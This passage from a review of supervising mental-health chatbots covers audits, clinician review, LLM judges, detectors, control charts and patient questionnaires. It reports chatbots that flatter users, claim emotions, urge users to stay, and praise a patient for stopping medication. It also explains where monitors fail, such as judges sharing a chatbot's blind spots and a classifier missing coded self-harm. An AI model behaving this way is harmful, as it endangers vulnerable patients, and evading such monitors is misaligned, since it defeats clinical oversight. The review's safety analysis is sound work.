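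The clinicians read only what the judge had flagged, so they could not find a case that both the judge and the classifier had missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who did not know how the software had classified them. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources every time.

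Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the chatbot fails to offer resources when needed in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved these risks, so a chatbot that failed half of the people who needed help would also have a rate of 0.5%. In the blinded sample, the chatbot succeeded in all six real cases, which gives a confidence interval for its success rate of 54% to 100%. The larger audit makes a rate near 54% unlikely, but a blinded sample would need many more than six real cases to rule it out.

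One user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not detect the risk. A clinician who read only one of those later conversations might have missed it too.

### Reviewers who don't report to a clinician

OpenAI also has staff review some conversations, but their warnings go to the user's friends or family. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company began releasing in May 2026. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept the invitation. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. A small, trained team then reviews the situation,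 and the company aims to finish within an hour.

If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a request to check in. The notice includes no transcript or details of the chat.

Human review before each notice should remove many of the detector's false alerts, but it can't catch the cases the detector misses. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many cases its staff review, how many notices they send or how often they meet the one-hour target.

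This feature could help someone who has no therapist, and a friend nearby may be able to act faster than a clinician with a full schedule. But it does not connect the reviewers with the clinicians treating the user. If the woman on sertraline nominated her sister, the sister might learn that something was wrong but not know about the tablets, and the psychologist and family doctor would not find out unless someone called them. Skipped doses alone would not trigger a notice, because the feature covers only self-harm.

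### What the workload buys

These reports show that people can supervise chatbots that talk to real patients, but the work required varied widely. A physician had to supervise every AMIE chat from start to finish. Mo's doctors had to rate each message, review the conversation and write to the patient, and Lizée and colleagues did not measure whether this took the doctors less time than answering the questions themselves. About 100 people used Therabot for about six hours each, so staff had to check the replies from more than 600 hours of use.

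At the same ten minutes per conversation, reading everything that Coach's clients wrote would have taken almost 59,000 hours, or the work of about 35 full-time reviewers over ten months. That would be expensive but possible for a company with 25,000 clinicians in its network. Reviewers' fading attention is a better reason than cost to read only a selection.

The evidence about detection is much weaker. Reviewers found real faults in almost every system, including medical advice that Therabot should not have given and a pattern of sycophancy that Grow Therapy had not caught before release. But these findings don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. Only the Ash audit used a blinded random sample to estimate what its detection had missed, and that sample covered just two kinds of risk and contained six real cases. None of the studies planted errors to test the reviewers or compared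 patients with and without supervision.

Some of the safest conversations were also the most closely supervised. AMIE's researchers excluded mental health complaints, and Mo handed distressed patients to a doctor. Therabot's riskier conversations were closely supervised too, but its trial lasted eight weeks. No published report describes close human review of high-risk patients' conversations with a chatbot over months of use.

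One open question is what share of poor conversations reviewers never see. Grow Therapy could answer it without new research, because its clinicians already read a random sample of unflagged conversations. The company would need to publish the share of conversations it flags, and how many its clinicians judged poor among the flagged conversations and in the unflagged sample.

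## Monitoring that would catch what review misses

Even a reviewer who missed nothing in the transcripts would not learn that a patient is sleeping badly, no longer sees friends or has stopped taking a medicine without telling anyone. Other measures could fill some of these gaps, but most come from psychotherapy, industry or airport security, and few have been studied in people who use chatbots.

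| Measure | Failure it could catch | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Routine outcome monitoring | A patient gets worse, for any reason | Trials in psychotherapy |
| Trajectory detectors | Risky replies recur | Real chat logs, without patient outcomes |
| Control charts | A regular score slowly changes | Industrial statistics, simulated users |
| Mixed samples | Automatic flags miss poor conversations | Supervised chatbots in real use |
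| Sessions read in sequence | The chatbot drifts or fails to follow up | Simulated chatbot users |
| Known test cases | Reviewers overlook failures | Experiments on clinicians, airport screening |
| Structured questions | Private use, isolation, changed decisions | Expert advice |
| Authority to pause | Nobody acts on a warning | Supervised chatbots, effect unmeasured |

### Regular questionnaires

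Routine outcome monitoring means regularly measuring a patient's symptoms or functioning by questionnaire and reporting the results to the clinician. The woman on sertraline could complete the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on her phone every week. If she got worse after stopping her tablets, her score would probably rise whether or not she mentioned the chatbot, and her psychologist could ask what had changed. Therapists need this help because they foresaw only one deterioration in 40 when researchers asked them to predict it.

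More advanced systems compare each score with how earlier patients with similar starting scores progressed. If a patient's symptoms are much worse than expected, the software marks the patient as "not on track" and warns the therapist.

Progress feedback improves outcomes slightly. The largest meta-analysis in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a review by de Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024), combined 58 studies and found that patients whose treatment included feedback did better by 0.15 standard deviations. This means a random patient with feedback has about a 54% chance of doing better than a random patient without it. For patients who were not on track, the effect was 0.17. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation*, a trial protocol, cites higher earlier estimates for these patients, from 0.22 to 0.53, and reports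 that a Cochrane review graded the evidence as low quality. One common weakness is that the therapist sees the same questionnaire that researchers use to measure success, so some patients may report improvement to please the therapist.

*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) reports a large trial in England's public therapy services. The trial randomly assigned 77 therapists, who treated 2,233 patients, to receive automatic warnings about patients who were not on track or only the usual charts of patients' scores. Therapists with warnings also had 6.5 hours of training and a procedure for discussing the warning with the patient, looking for obstacles, taking the case to a supervisor, making a plan, and using later scores to check it. Among patients who were not on track, those without feedback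 had 1.73 times the odds of ending treatment reliably worse. If, for illustration, 12% of these patients ended treatment reliably worse without feedback, about 7% would with it, or five fewer per 100.

The effect on average symptoms was smaller than the published figure suggests. Flagged patients with feedback finished 1.64 points lower on the PHQ-9 than those without it, which matches the reported effect of 0.23 standard deviations, but they had also started about one point lower. In the trial's adjusted model, the difference was about 0.8 points.

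False alarms were common. The software flagged 1,288 patients (58%), but fewer than 7.5% of patients in these services ended reliably worse, so at most about 13% of the flagged patients did. Repeated checks probably explain many of the flags. At any one session, about one comparable patient in ten would exceed the boundary. Two questionnaires at each of about five sessions after the first make about ten checks, which would flag 65% of ordinary patients at least once if the checks were independent (1 − 0.9^10). A patient's scores are not independent, so the true share would be lower. Some flags on patients who did not end reliably worse were still useful, because a patient who fails to improve may also need a different treatment.

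Warnings can also do harm. De Jong and colleagues describe studies in which feedback had no effect, or possibly a bad one, on people with very severe disorders. They also cite evidence that a warning can demoralise if it comes without instructions for solving the problem. So a clinic that buys the software but skips the training and supervision can't expect the English results.

A weekly questionnaire intrudes less on privacy than a transcript. But a depression score doesn't show whether the chatbot is the cause, and it can miss harms that feel good. Someone who is becoming manic, or who has replaced her friends with a chatbot that always agrees, may report that she has never felt better. These trials tested feedback on therapy, and nobody has shown that the same questionnaires make chatbot supervision safer.

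### Detectors that follow the chatbot's replies

A detector that monitors a chatbot's replies could flag a problem before the patient's symptoms change. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for eight behaviours. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

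The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, generated 47,062 replies, had a language model label them, and trained a simple classifier on the labels. In use, the classifier screens every reply, and a language model then judges only those it flags. On replies that a human annotator had labelled, this combination had a sensitivity of 76% and a positive predictive value of 86%, averaged over the eight behaviours.

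They then applied the detector to 6,237 replies in 705 real conversations from the same group of people who had reported psychological harm to Moore and colleagues. It flagged 14.9% of the replies, compared with 1.5% in a random sample from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. After the chatbot encouraged attachment, its next reply was 7.3 times as likely as average to do so again. After it claimed to have emotions, its next reply was 3.6 times as likely as average to do so again.

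Such clustering doesn't prove that one risky reply leads to another. Suppose a chatbot claims to have emotions in half of its replies to one user in five, and never to anyone else. The overall rate is 10%, but the rate just after a flagged reply is 50%, even though no conversation has escalated. Repeated flags would still help a clinic choose which conversations to read.

Akpinar and colleagues warn that a detection is not evidence that anyone came to harm. When a chatbot says it missed its user, one person may enjoy the message and forget it, while another may cancel an evening with friends. The detector cannot distinguish these cases, and nobody has yet tested which patterns of flags predict bad outcomes. The researchers also advise against using detections to judge individual users or conversations. A clinic that follows this advice could compare two versions of a chatbot by their flag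 rates, but it could not use a flag as grounds for recording in a patient's notes that the chatbot had harmed her.

Sending an alert for every flag would also produce too many alerts. At WildChat's rate of 1.5%, the psychologist whose 60 patients each receive 20 replies a night would get about 126 flags a week. Yet the AI's praise for skipping sertraline would not be flagged, because it fits none of the eight behaviours. A clinic would need to add detectors for medical advice and for agreement that grows over an evening.

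Other detectors estimate the patient's condition from the text. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a set of tests for software that tracks depression across counselling sessions, points out that accurate scores for single sessions do not guarantee an accurate trend. For example, a patient's true scores might be 10, 11, 12 and 13, while the software estimates 12, 12, 11 and 11. Each estimate is within two points, but the software reports a slight improvement in someone who is getting steadily worse. Mitchell and colleagues add that, without proper validation, such estimates only weakly approximate a person's mental state.

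### Judges with the same blind spots

Many of these detectors depend on an LLM judge, which may overlook the same things as the chatbot because developers train both in similar ways. If both treat warm agreement as good support, the judge will approve the replies that a clinician most needs to see.

The Microsoft detector's classifier learned from a language model's labels, so it may have learned that model's mistakes. The detector also reports a failure only when both the classifier and the judge flag it, so it misses any failure that either one misses. When the researchers ran the judge alone on excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, it flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body. Most of these flags seemed to come from role-play, such as stage directions about a hug. The classifiers were trained without role-play and flagged far fewer replies. Without more human labels, nobody can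 say how many of the judge's flags were right.

In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, an LLM judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view at an alpha of 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 among the clinicians. Results were stable across four judges from three model families. This supports using a judge for concrete questions about suicide within one conversation, but is much weaker support for using one to find slow harms, where clinicians have not yet agreed on the right answers. Choosing a judge from a different developer may help, but finding a blind spot that all the models share requires people to read conversations that no software selected.

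That remedy conflicts with privacy. Akpinar and colleagues suggest running detectors only on the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results and keeping them no longer than necessary, and testing detectors on synthetic or public conversations so that staff need not routinely read private ones. But replies often repeat what the user wrote, so leaving out the user's messages protects less than it seems to. And a clinic that never reads a random sample of its own conversations can't know what its detector misses in them. The researchers could not estimate sensitivity on real conversations because people checked only the replies that the software had flagged. Reading a small random sample with patients' consent seems a reasonable compromise.

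### A control chart, step by step

Slow change is hard to see because each step is small compared with ordinary variation. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up these steps. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes related methods for monitoring chatbots. The aim is to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms.

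Suppose that the woman on sertraline averaged 10 on the weekly depression questionnaire over ten stable weeks, and that her scores typically varied by about 2 points (their standard deviation). Her psychologist sets up the chart as follows:

1. Choose an allowance for ordinary variation, here 1 point, which is half the standard deviation.
2. Each week, subtract the average and the allowance from the new score. Here that means subtracting 11.
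3. Add the result to the running sum. If the sum falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Look into the case when the sum reaches a chosen threshold, here 5.

As a formula, with S for the running sum, x for the week's score, μ for the average and k for the allowance:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + x − μ − k)

These are her next ten weeks:

| Week | Score | Score minus 11 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
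| 1 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | 3 | 9 |

Her score never rises by more than two points in a week. Even in week 10 it is four points above her average, short of the six that the English trial counted as a reliable change. The chart signals in week 9 because four of the last five scores were above 11 and none was below it.

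A lower threshold would give an earlier signal and more false alarms. The following figures use a standard approximation, which assumes that a stable patient's scores vary independently from week to week:

| Threshold | Signal in the example | Average delay after a lasting 2-point rise | False alarms a year among 60 stable patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Week 7 | 3 weeks | 280 |
| 5 | Week 9 | 5 weeks | 45 |
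| 8 | Week 10 | 8 weeks | 9 |

At 15 minutes each, 45 false alarms take about 11 hours a year, which a psychologist could manage. But real scores are not independent. A bad week often follows another, so a real chart would give more false alarms. An inaccurate baseline can also add to them. With ten weeks of scores, the estimated average could easily be 0.6 points too low, and a threshold of 5 would then produce about three times as many false alarms. If a patient was already getting worse during those ten weeks, her baseline would include that decline as if it were normal.

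The method also works on counts from the chat, such as nights of use, repeated questions or flagged replies. For the chatbot whose rate of agreement rose from 51% to 90% over 40 sessions, software could count the agreements among ten replies in each session and use the first ten sessions as a baseline. A chart with a threshold of four standard deviations would then signal around session 25, when the chatbot was agreeing 75% of the time.

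The closest test of such a chart on conversations used simulated people with dementia. In *PersonaDrift*, Lai and Mihailidis (2025) generated 60 days of replies to a reminder system for eight simulated users and gradually made the replies flatter and shorter. A cumulative-sum chart with a baseline from each user's first ten replies detected the change with little delay and F1 scores above 0.98 out of 1 for most users. A chart that gives more weight to recent replies scored only 0.32 for a user whose mood regularly changed between morning and evening. Replies that gradually went off topic were harder to detect. Real patients would probably trigger more false alarms, because the researchers inserted the changes themselves and the simulated users had no holidays or bereavements to affect their replies.

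### Mixing the samples

Each way of choosing conversations to review misses some problems. Random samples contain few serious failures, automatic flags miss whatever the software doesn't recognise, and samples of long conversations leave out patients who write briefly every night. A clinic can use all three and keep separate counts for each.

Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a month. The software flags 500, another 500 are unusually long, and 9,000 are neither. Clinicians read 100 from each group, chosen at random:

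| Group | Conversations | Poor among the 100 read | Estimated poor in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| Long, not flagged | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 1 | 90 |

The service would have about 240 poor conversations, or 2.4%. If the clinic divided the 31 it found by the 300 it read, it would report 10.3%. The table also shows that the software flagged only about 42% of the poor conversations. Grow Therapy's report doesn't include this kind of figure.

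The estimate in the last row is the weakest because it depends on one conversation. Reviewers found one poor conversation in 100, so the true number in that group could be anywhere from 2 to about 490. Some of the 50 hours a month spent on reviews (300 at ten minutes each) should therefore move to the random sample, even though reviewers will find it dull.

The clinic could also sample separately by diagnosis. In simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery varied in frequency with users' vulnerabilities and aims, so an overall average could hide poor performance with some patients.

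Mixed sampling has some support from real use. The audit of the chatbot Ash found failures because clinicians read conversations that its safety classifier had not flagged. No study has compared different mixtures while keeping reading time equal.

### Several sessions of one patient

A reviewer who reads only single conversations, even a well-mixed sample of them, won't notice when a chatbot fails to ask about last week's crisis. To catch this, the reviewer has to read one patient's sessions in order. For the woman on sertraline, the reviewer could read two early sessions, two recent ones and any in which she mentioned her medication, noting what the chatbot knew, what it advised and whether it followed up.

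Simulations by Min and colleagues show that such omissions occur, but nobody has tested whether clinicians who read in sequence notice them. Automated reviewers don't necessarily read in sequence either. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues gave their LLM judge earlier sessions and summaries as background, but told it to evaluate only the current session. They also told it when the classifier had passed a conversation, which may have made it less likely to flag problems. A judge or clinician who looks for what the software missed should not know its verdict.

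Reading four sessions at ten minutes each takes 40 minutes per patient. A psychologist with 60 patients who did this for five of them each month would spend more than three hours a month and reach each patient once a year. It makes more sense to start with patients whose control chart has signalled and add a few others chosen at random.

Software could help clinicians review chats faster. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) introduces TheraTrack, which summarises clients' journals and questionnaires and links each summary to the original entries. In a pilot, 14 therapists found it less tiring than piecing the material together, and used the links to check the summaries. The same design could summarise chats. But the links only let therapists check what a summary includes, and the pilot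 did not establish how often they overlooked something the summary left out.

### Patients who move to another chatbot

Reading weeks of someone's conversations is the most intrusive of these measures, and patients may take their conversations elsewhere. The psychiatrist Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says in Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026) that people often tell chatbots what they can't tell others because they fear judgement. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because no person will read the messages may stop once a psychologist can read them.

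Whether monitoring still helps overall depends on how many leave and where they go. Suppose it prevents 20% of harm among patients who stay, while those who leave choose a chatbot that is twice as risky as the clinic's would be without monitoring. If a share m leaves, total harm relative to no monitoring is

0.8 × (1 − m) + 2 × m

This is below 1 only if m is less than one in six. If more patients leave, monitoring increases harm. No study has measured m, but a clinic could estimate it by surveying patients anonymously, before and after monitoring starts, about which chatbots they use.

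Clinics can reduce patients' incentive to switch to a private chatbot by telling them exactly who reads what and by starting with the least intrusive measure that could detect the problem. A weekly questionnaire and a count of the nights a patient used the chatbot reveal very little private information. The clinician could open transcripts only if these measures suggest a problem and the patient agrees. This delays detection, and some patients will refuse, but clinicians cannot review conversations that patients have with a private chatbot.

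### Known cases among the reviews

A clinic that finds few failures needs to know whether its reviewers would recognise one. It can find out by mixing conversations with known failures into the review queue. Airport security services run a similar test by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The experiments in which physicians checked faulty drafts also worked this way, but no published study of a supervised chatbot has included such a test.

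Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted failures. Their estimated sensitivity is 60%, though with only 20 cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the same reviewers find no failures in 150 random real conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(150 × 0.6), or 3.3%. The limit would be 2% if reviewers caught every failure, and 5.6% if their sensitivity were 36%. Reading the 20 extra cases takes a little over three hours.

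Planted cases should include the failures that reviewers are likely to miss. If all 20 contain a wrong dose, a high score is no evidence that reviewers would notice sycophancy. The simulated conversations of Bentley and colleagues could supply cases about suicide, because each simulated user had a set level of risk and openness about it. But clinicians in that study gave mixed ratings for the users' realism and for how well they conveyed the intended risk, so several experts should agree on the right answer before a clinic uses a case. For failures across sessions, the simulations by Min and colleagues are a better model because they were based on real chat histories.

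Frequent test cases might keep reviewers more alert, because people search harder when they expect to find something. But reviewers could also start to assume that a frightening message is a test. They should know that tests exist but treat every case as real, and the software should reveal a test immediately, before anyone calls a patient.

### Questions for the patient

Measures that depend on transcripts don't work when a patient uses a private chatbot, so the clinician has to ask about it. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, the psychiatrist Torous describes how more than 100 mental health clinicians responded to an invented case of a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who spends several hours a night with a chatbot and has stopped attending a helpful support group. Most clinicians were curious, but many did not ask how much he used it or when. Torous suggests asking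 how much and when the patient uses the chatbot, what they talk about with it, what they get from it, what it replaces, and whether they would share a transcript.

Tone also matters when clinicians ask patients about chatbot use. Shaddy Saba, an assistant professor of social work who co-wrote a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper on the subject, recommends mentioning that many people now use AI for emotional support, then asking "Is that the case for you?" *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* advises clinicians to find out whether the chatbot supplements or replaces professional care, and to record the discussion in their notes.

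*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) proposes the most detailed method, a structured interview called STaar. It rates emotional reliance, reassurance and checking, belief that the AI has a mind, trust in its claims, and what the patient has given up for it. The interviewer records hours of use but doesn't score them, so drafting emails with AI all day doesn't raise a patient's score. A particularly useful question is how the patient knew when to stop. A patient who stopped because the task was finished was probably using the AI as a tool, but stopping only once the answer felt right may be a sign of reassurance seeking.

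The interview takes 20 to 30 minutes, too long for every appointment, and its validation study is still under way. A shorter set, asked the same way each time, might look like this:

| Question | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| On how many nights last week did you use it, and how late? | Rising use, lost sleep |
| Whom else did you talk to about your worries? | Withdrawal from other people |
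| Did you ask it the same thing more than once? | A cycle of reassurance |
| Has it led you to change, stop or put off any treatment? | Skipped medication, dropped care |
| Would you show me a conversation that mattered to you? | What the chatbot actually wrote |

The fourth question is most likely to reveal that the patient stopped taking sertraline. The answers about nights and people are numbers, so the psychologist can also plot them on a control chart. The questions take about five minutes and intrude little on the patient's privacy, but nobody knows their sensitivity. A patient can conceal the answer, and someone with a delusion will not describe it as one.

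Questionnaires for dependence on chatbots are no more established. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven, all in early stages of validation. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. Researchers who have applied a cut-off have classed many people as dependent on AI, including 17% of Chinese adolescents in a study Vasiliu cites, and 24% a semester later. Comparing a patient's score with her own earlier scores needs no cut-off and is probably more useful for now.

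### Someone who can pause the chatbot

Each measure so far produces a signal, which helps only if someone acts on it. A clinic that provides a chatbot should name a person who can pause it without waiting for a committee, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The clinic should also have written rules for when to pause the chatbot, how quickly to respond, and who contacts the patient.

Pausing the chatbot for everyone makes sense when the fault is in the chatbot itself. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists model updates, changes in users and changes to safety rules among the reasons a system's behaviour may drift after release. If flagged replies double the week after an update, the named person could return to the previous version while reviewers read a sample. If the alarm turns out to be false, thousands of patients will have had an older chatbot, or none,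 for some hours or days, which is usually bearable if the clinic has told them where else to get help.

Pausing the chatbot for one patient is riskier. A person in distress may feel abandoned, and can open another chatbot within a minute. Zaboski and colleagues warn that when treatment blocks reassurance from AI, patients may seek it from search engines, forums or relatives. Someone should therefore telephone the patient at the time of the pause, or before it if it is safe to wait.

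AMIE's supervisors and Grow Therapy's software could both stop a conversation, so the arrangement is feasible. There is no evidence on whether naming a responsible person reduces harm. The closest support comes from the English therapy trial, where therapists received both warnings and a procedure, but the trial could not separate the procedure's effect from that of the warnings.

Giving clinicians authority also makes them responsible, and more data could add duties they don't have time to fulfil. If a chart shows a warning on Friday evening and the psychologist opens it on Tuesday, the patient's family may ask why nobody acted. Before using any of these measures, the clinic should decide who reads each signal, by when, and in which paid hours, and should tell patients when nobody is watching. If it cannot staff the follow-up, it should collect less. The psychologist who sees the woman on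 sertraline every second Tuesday may be able to act reliably on only a weekly questionnaire and a direct question about her medication.
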